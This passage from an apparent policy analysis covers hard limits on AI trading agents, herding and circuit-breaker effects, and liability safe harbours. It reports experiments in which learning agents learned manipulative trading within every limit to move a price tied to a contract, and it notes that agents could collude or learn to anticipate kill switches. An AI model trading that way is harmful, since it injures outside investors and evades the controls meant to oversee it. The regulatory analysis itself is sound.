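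The size of these effects in real markets is less certain. A discussant of related work by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand wanted the model calibrated to the size of the financial crisis, and pointed out that volatility increases with traders' risky holdings only over part of the range. Within that part, the feedback also works upwards, because rising prices lead traders to hold more.

Data on banks and similar firms fit the theory. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) found that these firms' leverage, meaning assets divided by equity, tends to fall when their value at risk rises. If a firm keeps its equity equal to its value at risk, its leverage is 1/(2.33 × volatility), so leverage halves when volatility doubles. The paper's model makes weaker assumptions but also implies large sales in downturns. Neither the model nor the correlation proves that the limits cause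 the sales, since lenders also demand more collateral in a crisis.

A recent episode in British government bonds (gilts) is similarly suggestive. After the conflict with Iran began in 2026, hedge funds unwound positions that many of them shared. They cut their net borrowing against gilts by 21 per cent, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). Two-year yields rose by 1.00 percentage point in the UK, compared with 0.61 in the US and 0.72 in Germany. The committee believes the funds' selling amplified the move, but the market kept working. It describes the unwinding as the funds' decision and does not say whether risk limits forced it.

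### Trading before a halt

A circuit breaker halts a whole market when prices fall by a set amount. Every agent faces the same threshold and can see how close prices are to it.

Suppose an agent has to sell 100 lots today. Spreading the sale over the day costs 2 ticks a lot, while selling everything at once costs 5. A halt would leave the agent with 50 unsold lots, at an extra loss of 20 ticks each. If p is the probability of a halt, the expected costs in tick-lots are

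spread the sale: 200 + 1,000p

sell at once: 500

The agent should therefore sell immediately when p exceeds 30 per cent. If many agents face similar costs, they all sell at about the same point, and their sales make the halt even more likely. An action mask would not prevent this, because each sale is a permitted order.

Economists call it the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) derive it from an equilibrium model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, volatility rises drastically, trading activity jumps, and returns become more skewed towards large losses as the price approaches the circuit breaker's threshold. They report that market data support these predictions. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that a circuit breaker tends to lower the price and make it more volatile, so having one makes the market more likely to reach the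 threshold.

China introduced a circuit breaker with a 5 per cent threshold in January 2016. It halted trading on two of its first four days, and China quickly abolished it, according to MIT Sloan. This is weak evidence for the magnet effect, because the market might have fallen 5 per cent on both days without it.

Halts can also push trading to another market. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) analyses a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller one. Traders move to the smaller market before the halt, so volatility and liquidity fall in the main market and rise in the smaller one. A regulator that watched only the main market could wrongly conclude that the halt rule had calmed trading overall.

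Evidence on daily price limits for individual securities is mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) finds no consensus among earlier studies. One study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to turn back near the limit, while another found a magnet effect in Korean stocks. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits calm trading, but it also tests for the early trading that Subrahmanyam predicted. The trades it classes as suboptimal make up 20 to 40 per cent of trades on days when a stock hits its limit, and a larger share of the volume, so some traders may rush even where the limit calms the market overall.

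### What regulators have said about AI agents

In November 2024, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, named market correlations as one of four main AI-related vulnerabilities, according to Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*. The Bank of England has similarly argued that firms using similar models and data may take similar positions and sell together in a crisis. But AI could also reduce herding through better risk management and more personalised investment strategies, as PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports.

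Regulators had little data to test either possibility. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports a survey answered by authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few of them collected data on AI-related correlations, and none collected AI monitoring data more than once a year, which is too seldom to detect agents acting together for a few minutes. The FSB acknowledged "little empirical evidence" on the effects of such correlations (Insurance Journal, 2025). The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 chapter on AI in capital markets drew on discussions with market participants, academics and AI vendors, and on counts of patent applications. These sources can show what firms plan to do, but they do not measure whether agents trade alike.

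In March 2026, the Bank of England's committee found little evidence that firms used advanced AI, such as language-model agents, in their core trading. Firms considered it too unpredictable. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) lists algorithmic and high-frequency trading among current uses of AI, but describes early adopters as mainly using traditional machine learning. The two findings are compatible, and shared limits could matter for these older systems too.

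The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and explained why firms might not deal with them unprompted. A firm that deploys an agent receives the profit, but the whole market is harmed if prices become more prone to sharp moves. Limits create the same problem, because the firm that sells first under a value-at-risk limit protects itself and leaves other firms with the extra volatility.

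Later warnings were more direct. In June 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents could amplify volatility if they responded alike to the same triggers. She raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches against faulty models (The Business Times, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*). In November, committee member Jonathan Hall said that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's report that month examined agents at different institutions that respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

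The FSB's guidance for individual firms could create a new shared limit. In its draft, the FSB suggested human approval for transactions above certain thresholds (CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*). In the final version, from October 2026, it asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for approval (CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*). If many firms chose the same trigger, such as a given level of volatility, their agents would all stop at the same time to wait for approval, including those about to buy.

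### The missing experiment

The Bank of England is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out when AI trading agents herd. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee that the work uses simulations and could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy. She gave no results. A shared hard limit can also make agents act alike, even when their strategies differ.

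Experiments such as those of Byrd, and of Borjigin and He, put one learning agent among programmed traders, so they cannot show what happens when many agents learn under the same limit. The agents might learn to sell before the limit binds, as they would before a halt, and so deepen a fall in prices. But an agent might also learn to keep some room under its limit, because it can profit by buying from others that are forced to sell, and its buying would soften the fall.

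A researcher could train three groups of 20 agents in the same simulator: one with identical limits, one with different limits that have the same average, and one with no limits. The researcher would then expose each group to the same shocks and compare the fall in price, the remaining depth and the number of agents at their limits. In real markets, ESMA expects each firm to record how often its limits block orders, but a regulator would have to match the exact times across firms to tell whether many limits had blocked orders at once.

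### The case for common limits

The strongest research on feedback concerns limits that force sales. Caps on order size do not force sales, and they can prevent the shock that starts the feedback. For example, Citigroup's mistaken sale of $1.4 billion of shares pushed a European index down by 4 per cent.

Suppose a faulty agent tries to sell $5 billion in the market from the earlier example. Each $1 billion sold raises volatility by 0.1 percentage points, so volatility rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent, and the 20 agents with value-at-risk limits have to sell $2.9 billion in the first round. If the faulty agent's firm caps its total sales at $0.5 billion, volatility rises only to 1.05 per cent and the others have to sell about $0.4 billion. Nobody knows in advance which firm will have the fault, so every firm needs such a cap.

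Value-at-risk limits can force firms to sell in a crisis, but without them firms would enter the crisis with larger positions, and one that failed might have to sell everything. In Zigrand and Danielsson's model, common value-at-risk rules reduce liquidity, make prices move together and may even prevent a market from clearing, but they also lessen each firm's incentive to take risks at others' expense. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, finds that under some conditions a value-at-risk rule on banks dampens shocks.

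There are also arguments for trading halts. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare some market falls to bank runs, in which coordination failures send prices into a downward spiral. A halt is the standard tool for interrupting such a spiral, although they consider halts poorly understood. A halt can also outlast the fault that caused it. In the simulated market of *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), the periods in which erroneous and stop-loss orders arrive continue to elapse during a halt. However, *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers during the 1987 crash and still suffered some of the largest losses.

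### Remedies and their costs

To protect the market in a fall, the limits have to allow bids as well as orders that reduce an agent's own risk, because most orders that reduce risk in a fall are sales. If each of the twenty market makers in the first example kept a bid for 5 lots after the fall, the book would display 150 lots instead of 50. If those bids filled and the price fell another 10 ticks, each agent would lose 50 tick-lots. The firm would also have to keep part of the position limit unused all day to make room for these purchases.

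Tightening limits in steps spreads out forced sales. Suppose an agent that exceeds its value-at-risk limit has to sell only a quarter of the excess each day. When volatility doubles, the 20 agents sell $1.1 billion on the first day instead of $4.3 billion. If volatility returns to 1 per cent overnight, they need not sell the rest. But each agent still holds $376 million after its first sale, with a value at risk of $17.5 million against a limit of $10 million. In a long crisis, that delay could be expensive, and a firm that ignored the schedule would get a better price by selling before the others. A firm that tightens in steps should therefore also keep a higher limit that applies immediately.

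Different thresholds have a similar effect. If half of the agents used a slower estimate of volatility, which had reached only 1.2 per cent on the first day, those ten would sell $72 million each and total sales would be $2.9 billion. The slower firms would carry more risk in the meantime, and a regulator would struggle to justify assigning different limits to competitors. Limits can still differ if firms calibrate their own, as ESMA expects, but not if they all buy the same software and keep its default settings. Different thresholds also stop helping when a shock is large enough to exceed all of them.

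*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering market-wide halts based on volatility instead of price, which weakens the magnet effect in its model. Agents might still learn to anticipate the trigger, and their sales would raise the volatility that sets it off. A kill switch for AI agents would have the same weakness if agents could predict when someone would use it.

Firms find almost no feedback when each tests alone, and joint tests address this problem. The Bank of England already runs exercises that examine how banks and other financial firms would respond to a shock and how their responses would interact. The current one covers private markets. In an exercise on trading limits, the Bank could ask each firm what its agents would have to sell if volatility reached 2 per cent, add up the answers, estimate the new volatility, and ask again. In the example, each firm would report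 a manageable sale of $215 million, and the Bank would see the $4.3 billion total only by adding up the reports.

A firm can calculate forced sales from its limits, but it has to run a learning agent to find out what else the agent would do. The most realistic test would therefore put many firms' agents into one simulator. Firms would be reluctant to take part, because anyone who learned the thresholds could sell just before the agents had to and buy the shares back at a lower price. A regulator would have to run the simulator and keep each firm's limits secret from the other firms.

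## Whether built-in limits should reduce a firm's liability

A firm that has built and tested hard limits may expect to be held less liable if its agent causes harm anyway. Lawmakers could provide for this through a safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from some or all liability if it met stated conditions.

### An agent that obeys every limit

Suppose a firm has agreed to sell 1 million shares to an acquirer at the day's average traded price on Exchange A. The firm's agent trades the stock on Exchanges A and B, and the agent's reward includes the value of the contract. The agent buys 100,000 shares in small orders on both exchanges. The purchases on B raise the price there, sellers on A raise their prices too, and the average on A ends the day 20 cents higher than it otherwise would have. The agent later resells the shares at a loss of $30,000. The contract brings in an extra $200,000,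 so the firm is $170,000 ahead.

A regulator calls the agent's trading manipulation, although every order was inside the price collar and under the size limit. The agent never exceeded 10 per cent of either exchange's volume, cancelled no orders and never traded with itself, but none of its limits accounted for the contract.

The example is based on experiments that Rauterberg (2025) describes in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*. He and his colleagues used two learning methods to train agents in a simulated stock market. The agents' only goal was profit, and they held a contract tied to the average traded price. Under both methods, the agents learned to trade heavily at a loss to move that average. The other traders in the market gained from these losing trades. The main losers were outsiders whose contracts depended on the average, like the acquirer in the example.

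### Four liability rules

Suppose the regulator would normally fine the firm $500,000, and the acquirer claims the $200,000 it overpaid. Built-in limits could affect these amounts in four ways:

| Rule | Fine | Compensation | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection for approved limits | $0 | $0 | Were the limits approved and working? |
| Presumption of compliance that can be rebutted | $0 or $500,000 | $0 or $200,000 | Should the firm have known that its limits missed this trading? |
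| Lower penalty only (here by 60%) | $200,000 | $200,000 | How good were the limits? |
| No effect | $500,000 | $200,000 | Was the trading manipulation? |

The last two rows assume that the regulator and the acquirer can prove manipulation, which may be difficult. Rauterberg explains that US law generally requires both a manipulative act and intent, and that either may be hard to prove when an agent has learned the strategy by itself. He cites work on this problem by Yadav, Scopino, Fletcher, and Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl. Hall (2026) similarly argues in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control.

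If nobody at the firm intended to move the average, the firm might therefore owe nothing even under the fourth rule. A safe harbour would then add some certainty but little protection. It would matter much more if firms were liable for their agents' actions regardless of intent, so anyone who proposes a safe harbour has to specify which liability rule it would modify.

### What current law gives a firm

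The US market access rule requires a broker-dealer's controls to be "reasonably designed", but fulfilling this duty is not a defence to a charge of manipulation. The controls in the example might well satisfy an inspector, because they would have stopped erroneous and oversized orders, but the regulator could still bring its case. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a law journal note on insider trading, argues that existing legal obligations are not enough to protect firms that use AI from liability.

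Under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the US Securities Exchange Act, the SEC can discipline a brokerage firm for failing to supervise someone who broke securities law. The firm has a defence if its procedures could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect the violation, and if it carried them out without reason to think that anyone was ignoring them. However, the section concerns supervision of another person, and a learning agent may not count as one.

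In the EU, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that secures a price at an artificial level, and a regulator can impose an administrative fine without proving intent. The trader can defend itself by showing that it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Staying within pre-trade limits does not by itself prove either.

Article 9 of the same regulation lists conditions for legitimate behaviour, but they concern insider dealing. A firm that holds inside information is not presumed to have traded on it if effective internal arrangements kept the information from the people who decided to trade and the firm did not encourage them to do so. The regulator can still find a violation if it establishes an illegitimate reason for the trades. This provision is close to the second rule in the table, and a legislator could use it as a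 model for a rule on manipulation.

ESMA holds that a firm remains fully and solely responsible for meeting the EU's algorithmic trading rules when it uses another company's algorithm. A contract can assign tasks to the supplier but cannot transfer regulatory accountability. ESMA also reminds firms that they need effective controls to keep their trading systems from being used for market abuse. Its briefing does not provide for reduced liability when a firm's limits worked as designed.

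Companies are more likely to get credit for their controls when a court or regulator sets the penalty. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines for convicted organisations, a company's culpability score starts at 5, and an effective compliance programme can lower it by 3. With no other adjustments, this changes the multiplier on the base fine from between 1 and 2 to between 0.4 and 0.8, which is the 60 per cent reduction used in the table. A company can lose the credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence.

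These guidelines apply to criminal cases. The SEC has said since 2001 that in civil cases it considers whether a company policed itself before the misconduct, reported it, repaired the damage and cooperated. EU regulators must consider the firm's degree of responsibility and what it has done to prevent the misconduct from happening again. A firm with good limits can use them as evidence under any of these policies, but it can't calculate the benefit in advance.

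### The closest proposal

There appears to be no established proposal to protect firms specifically for building hard limits into trading agents. The closest is a clause in the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023), a bill by U.S. senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy that Congress did not pass.

If an AI model violated securities law, the clause would treat anyone who deployed it as having had any intent or negligence the law requires for that violation. The deployer would be liable as if it had committed the act itself, unless it "took reasonable steps to prevent such acts, practices, conduct and outcome". Such steps could include written policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations.

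Rauterberg reads this as a negligence rule, or as strict liability with a defence of reasonable caution. The two readings can lead to different results when the evidence is thin, because the regulator has to prove carelessness under an ordinary negligence rule, while the firm has to prove reasonable caution if that is a defence. A firm relying on the defence loses if its logs are missing.

In the example, the clause would make it irrelevant that nobody intended to raise the average. The firm would argue that its limits were reasonable steps, but the exception refers to steps to prevent "such acts", so a cap on order size would probably not be enough. The firm would need a control aimed at this kind of trading, such as a check on purchases that benefit a contract tied to the same price. The exception also seems to remove only the presumption of intent, so a regulator with real evidence of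 intent could still use that evidence.

Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, on 6 August 2026. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary of the bill, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules on how firms test and monitor AI, how people oversee it and where its use should be restricted. A firm would still have to obey securities law when it relied on AI. The summary does not mention the "reasonable steps" exception, so it is unclear whether the new version includes it.

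### Defences in state AI laws

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to organisations that discover their own violations in certain ways. These include testing, and internal review by an organisation that substantially complies with a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute.

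The defence would not help the firm in the example. The Texas law targets uses such as encouraging self-harm and unlawful discrimination, not market manipulation, and a state cannot excuse a breach of federal securities law. A general framework is also a poor substitute for specific limits. It may require a company to identify and manage its risks, but it does not determine whether a cap should be 1,000 shares or 5 million.

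California considered stronger protection in an early draft of a bill, SB 813. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) describes the draft as giving civil immunity for harm caused by AI that had been certified by a private body designated by the state's attorney general. The draft's digest, reproduced by LegiPlex, calls the protection an affirmative defence, which a defendant has to prove, and applies it to claims for personal injury or property damage. The defence would therefore probably not cover a loss on a contract tied to a share price.

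The governor signed a much-changed version of the bill on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney, describes the law as a voluntary framework under which independent organisations will assess AI systems from 1 January. A company hoping for legal protection should check the enacted text for any defence before paying for an assessment.

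Another California law, AB 316, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously (*New Laws 2026*). As summarised there, the law does not stop the defendant from arguing that it took reasonable care, so a similar rule could coexist with a safe harbour for trading firms.

### The case for protection

An examiner can test a hard limit much more easily than an intention. If a firm claims that its gateway blocks orders above 1,000 shares, the examiner can send an order for 1,001 in a test environment. No similar test can determine what a neural network was "trying" to do. Rauterberg expects securities law to rely more on rules set in advance and less on punishing individuals afterwards, partly because AI will operate too fast and on too large a scale for case-by-case enforcement. A safe harbour based on tested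 limits would fit this approach, though he does not propose one.

Legal certainty also helps honest firms. When a market maker trades on two exchanges, its hedges sometimes move a price that affects another of its contracts. If the firm cannot tell which trades a regulator will later call manipulation, it may quote less or stop using its trading agent. An approved list of limits would give it a standard to meet before it trades.

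Protection from liability can also make limits more profitable to install. Suppose an agent without limits has a 3 per cent chance each year of causing an incident that costs the firm $10 million in fines and compensation, and an approved list of limits lowers the chance to 1 per cent. If limits do not affect liability, installing them saves the firm an expected $200,000 a year. If they protect it fully, they save the whole expected cost of $300,000. A protected firm would also have less reason to avoid tests that might produce evidence against it.

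Related ideas have support outside trading. NTIA, a US government agency that studied AI accountability, notes in *Liability Rules and Standards* that the national cybersecurity strategy recommends safe harbours alongside new liability rules. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the source of SB 813. In finance, Senator Mike Rounds has proposed a "sandbox" in which companies that met certain conditions could test AI without fear of sanctions (PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*). Unlike the safe harbour discussed here, a sandbox covers approved trials rather than ordinary trading.

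### The case against protection

A firm with full protection has little financial reason to install a control not on the list. Suppose the firm above has installed the approved limits, leaving a 1 per cent chance of an incident. A second control, which compares the agent's trades with the firm's contracts, would cost $40,000 a year and halve that chance. Each incident costs other people $10 million. They recover only $4 million, because many never learn why they lost money, and a $6 million fine makes up the difference.

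The second control is worth having, since it prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year. Whether the firm buys it depends on the rule:

| Rule | Expected liability without the control | With the control | Does the firm pay $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | $0 | $0 | No |
| Rebuttable presumption | $50,000 | $0 | Yes |
| Fine reduced by 60% | $64,000 | $32,000 | No |
| No effect | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |

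The presumption row assumes that a regulator or court sets the presumption aside in half of incidents if the firm lacks the second control, and never if the firm has it. The presumption then rewards the firm for dealing with a known gap. If the firm expected to lose its protection in fewer than 40 per cent of incidents, it would skip the control. The discount also fails in this example, because the firm gets it for the approved limits alone. A regulator could fix this by reserving part of the discount for firms that look for risks beyond the list.

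Approved limits can go out of date, as Citigroup's price-move threshold from March 2020 did. Limits written into law would probably take even longer to change. Learning agents make the problem worse because retraining can produce conduct that did not exist when the limits were approved. Kurshan and colleagues argue that validating a model once is inadequate if its behaviour changes, and approving its limits once is inadequate for the same reason.

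The approved list would also be public, or at least familiar to every firm that used it. A firm that wanted to manipulate a price could train an agent inside those limits, keep whatever strategy emerged, and avoid writing down its intention. Full protection would cover both this firm and an honest one. A rebuttable presumption would let the regulator use training records and internal messages to tell them apart.

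Finally, fully protecting the firm from liability leaves the loss with people who had no part in choosing the limits. In the example, the acquirer would lose $200,000 while the firm kept a profit of $170,000. This matters beyond the individual case because, as Yadav (2016) explains in *Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, securities are claims on future cash flows that investors find hard to value without trustworthy information, and the risk of fraud, mistakes or manipulation can discourage them from investing.

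Some officials and advocacy groups want the law to move in the opposite direction. In *Building A Regulatory Framework for AI in Financial Markets*, Johnson, then a commissioner of the CFTC, the US futures regulator, called for heavier penalties on "bad actors" who use AI for fraud or manipulation. Her deterrence argument is weaker when applied to a firm that tried to prevent the conduct. Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026) reports that 78 organisations opposed a sandbox provision in a cryptocurrency bill because it would waive federal laws for financial firms' AI test projects. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Letter to Congress Opposing “AI Sandbox” Provision in CLARITY Act* (2026) objects that some firms could seek exemptions merely by claiming to be small businesses testing an innovative technology.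 A safe harbour that required proof of working limits would avoid this objection, but not the complaint that victims lose protection.

These arguments are stronger against full protection than against a presumption. A legislator could weaken them further by letting the firm's limits create a presumption against a fine while still requiring the firm to compensate anyone harmed by trading that met the legal definition of manipulation. In the example, the firm would pay the acquirer $200,000 and end up $30,000 worse off. In the US, Congress would also have to change the intent requirement for the acquirer's claim, or the acquirer might recover nothing.

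### What a firm would have to prove

Whichever form the protection took, the firm should have to prove the facts that only it can document. Four matter most.

**The limits were active.** To show this, the firm needs a record for each order of which checks ran, the data they used and the result. A configuration file with a limit of 1,000 shares does not show that any program applied the limit. The firm can compare its records with the exchange's. If the exchange received 48,210 orders and the firm's log contains only 48,207 approvals, at least three orders may have bypassed the checks. An absence of alerts proves little, so it cannot replace these records.

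**Nobody altered the limits.** ESMA requires firms to time-stamp, approve and record all material changes to their algorithms. A firm can also calculate a cryptographic hash of the file containing the limits, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and deposit it with someone outside the firm each day. A matching hash proves that the file is the same, but not that the trading system used it, so the firm still needs the order records. Cryptographic proofs like those Borjigin and He propose could add to this evidence.

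A regulator should judge whether the limits were suitably set by what the firm knew or could have found out at the time. Otherwise every incident would prove that the limits were too loose. In the example, the firm could have trained one group of agents with the contract in their reward and another without it. If the first group bought 100,000 shares on average and the second bought 30,000, the contract would account for most of the purchases. A firm should lose its protection if it saw this result and changed nothing, or if it had an obvious reason to run the test and chose not to. The firm would also have to show that its limits applied to the combined total when its agent split orders between exchanges.

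**Other people tested them.** In the EU, a firm's risk management function is primarily responsible for the annual self-assessment of its trading systems. Internal audit, if there is one, reviews the result, and senior management approves it. These people may be independent of the traders, but they all work for the firm that would benefit from the safe harbour. The EU's AI Act does not fill this gap, because algorithmic trading is not currently among the high-risk uses that require a conformity assessment.

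California's bill suggests how outside testing could work. An Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version describes registered auditors, procedures for suspending them, and two levels of standards, a minimum level for legal requirements and an advanced level for systems that substantially exceeded them. A trading regulator could similarly reserve a safe harbour for firms that exceeded the basic pre-trade controls. But if each firm chose and paid its own auditor, auditors would have a reason to be lenient. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself, or by retesting a random sample of the firms they approved.

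If a firm rents its agent, much of the evidence may belong to the supplier. ESMA expects firms to have access to the supplier's data, test documents and records, and to be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. A safe harbour could require the same. With retail agents, it is unclear who should bear the burden of proof. On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking the SEC what responsibilities brokers and AI developers have when agents trade for retail customers, and whether existing law is sufficient (Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026)). If the broker sets the limits, a company supplies the model and the customer chooses the goal, each controls only part of what would be examined under a safe harbour.
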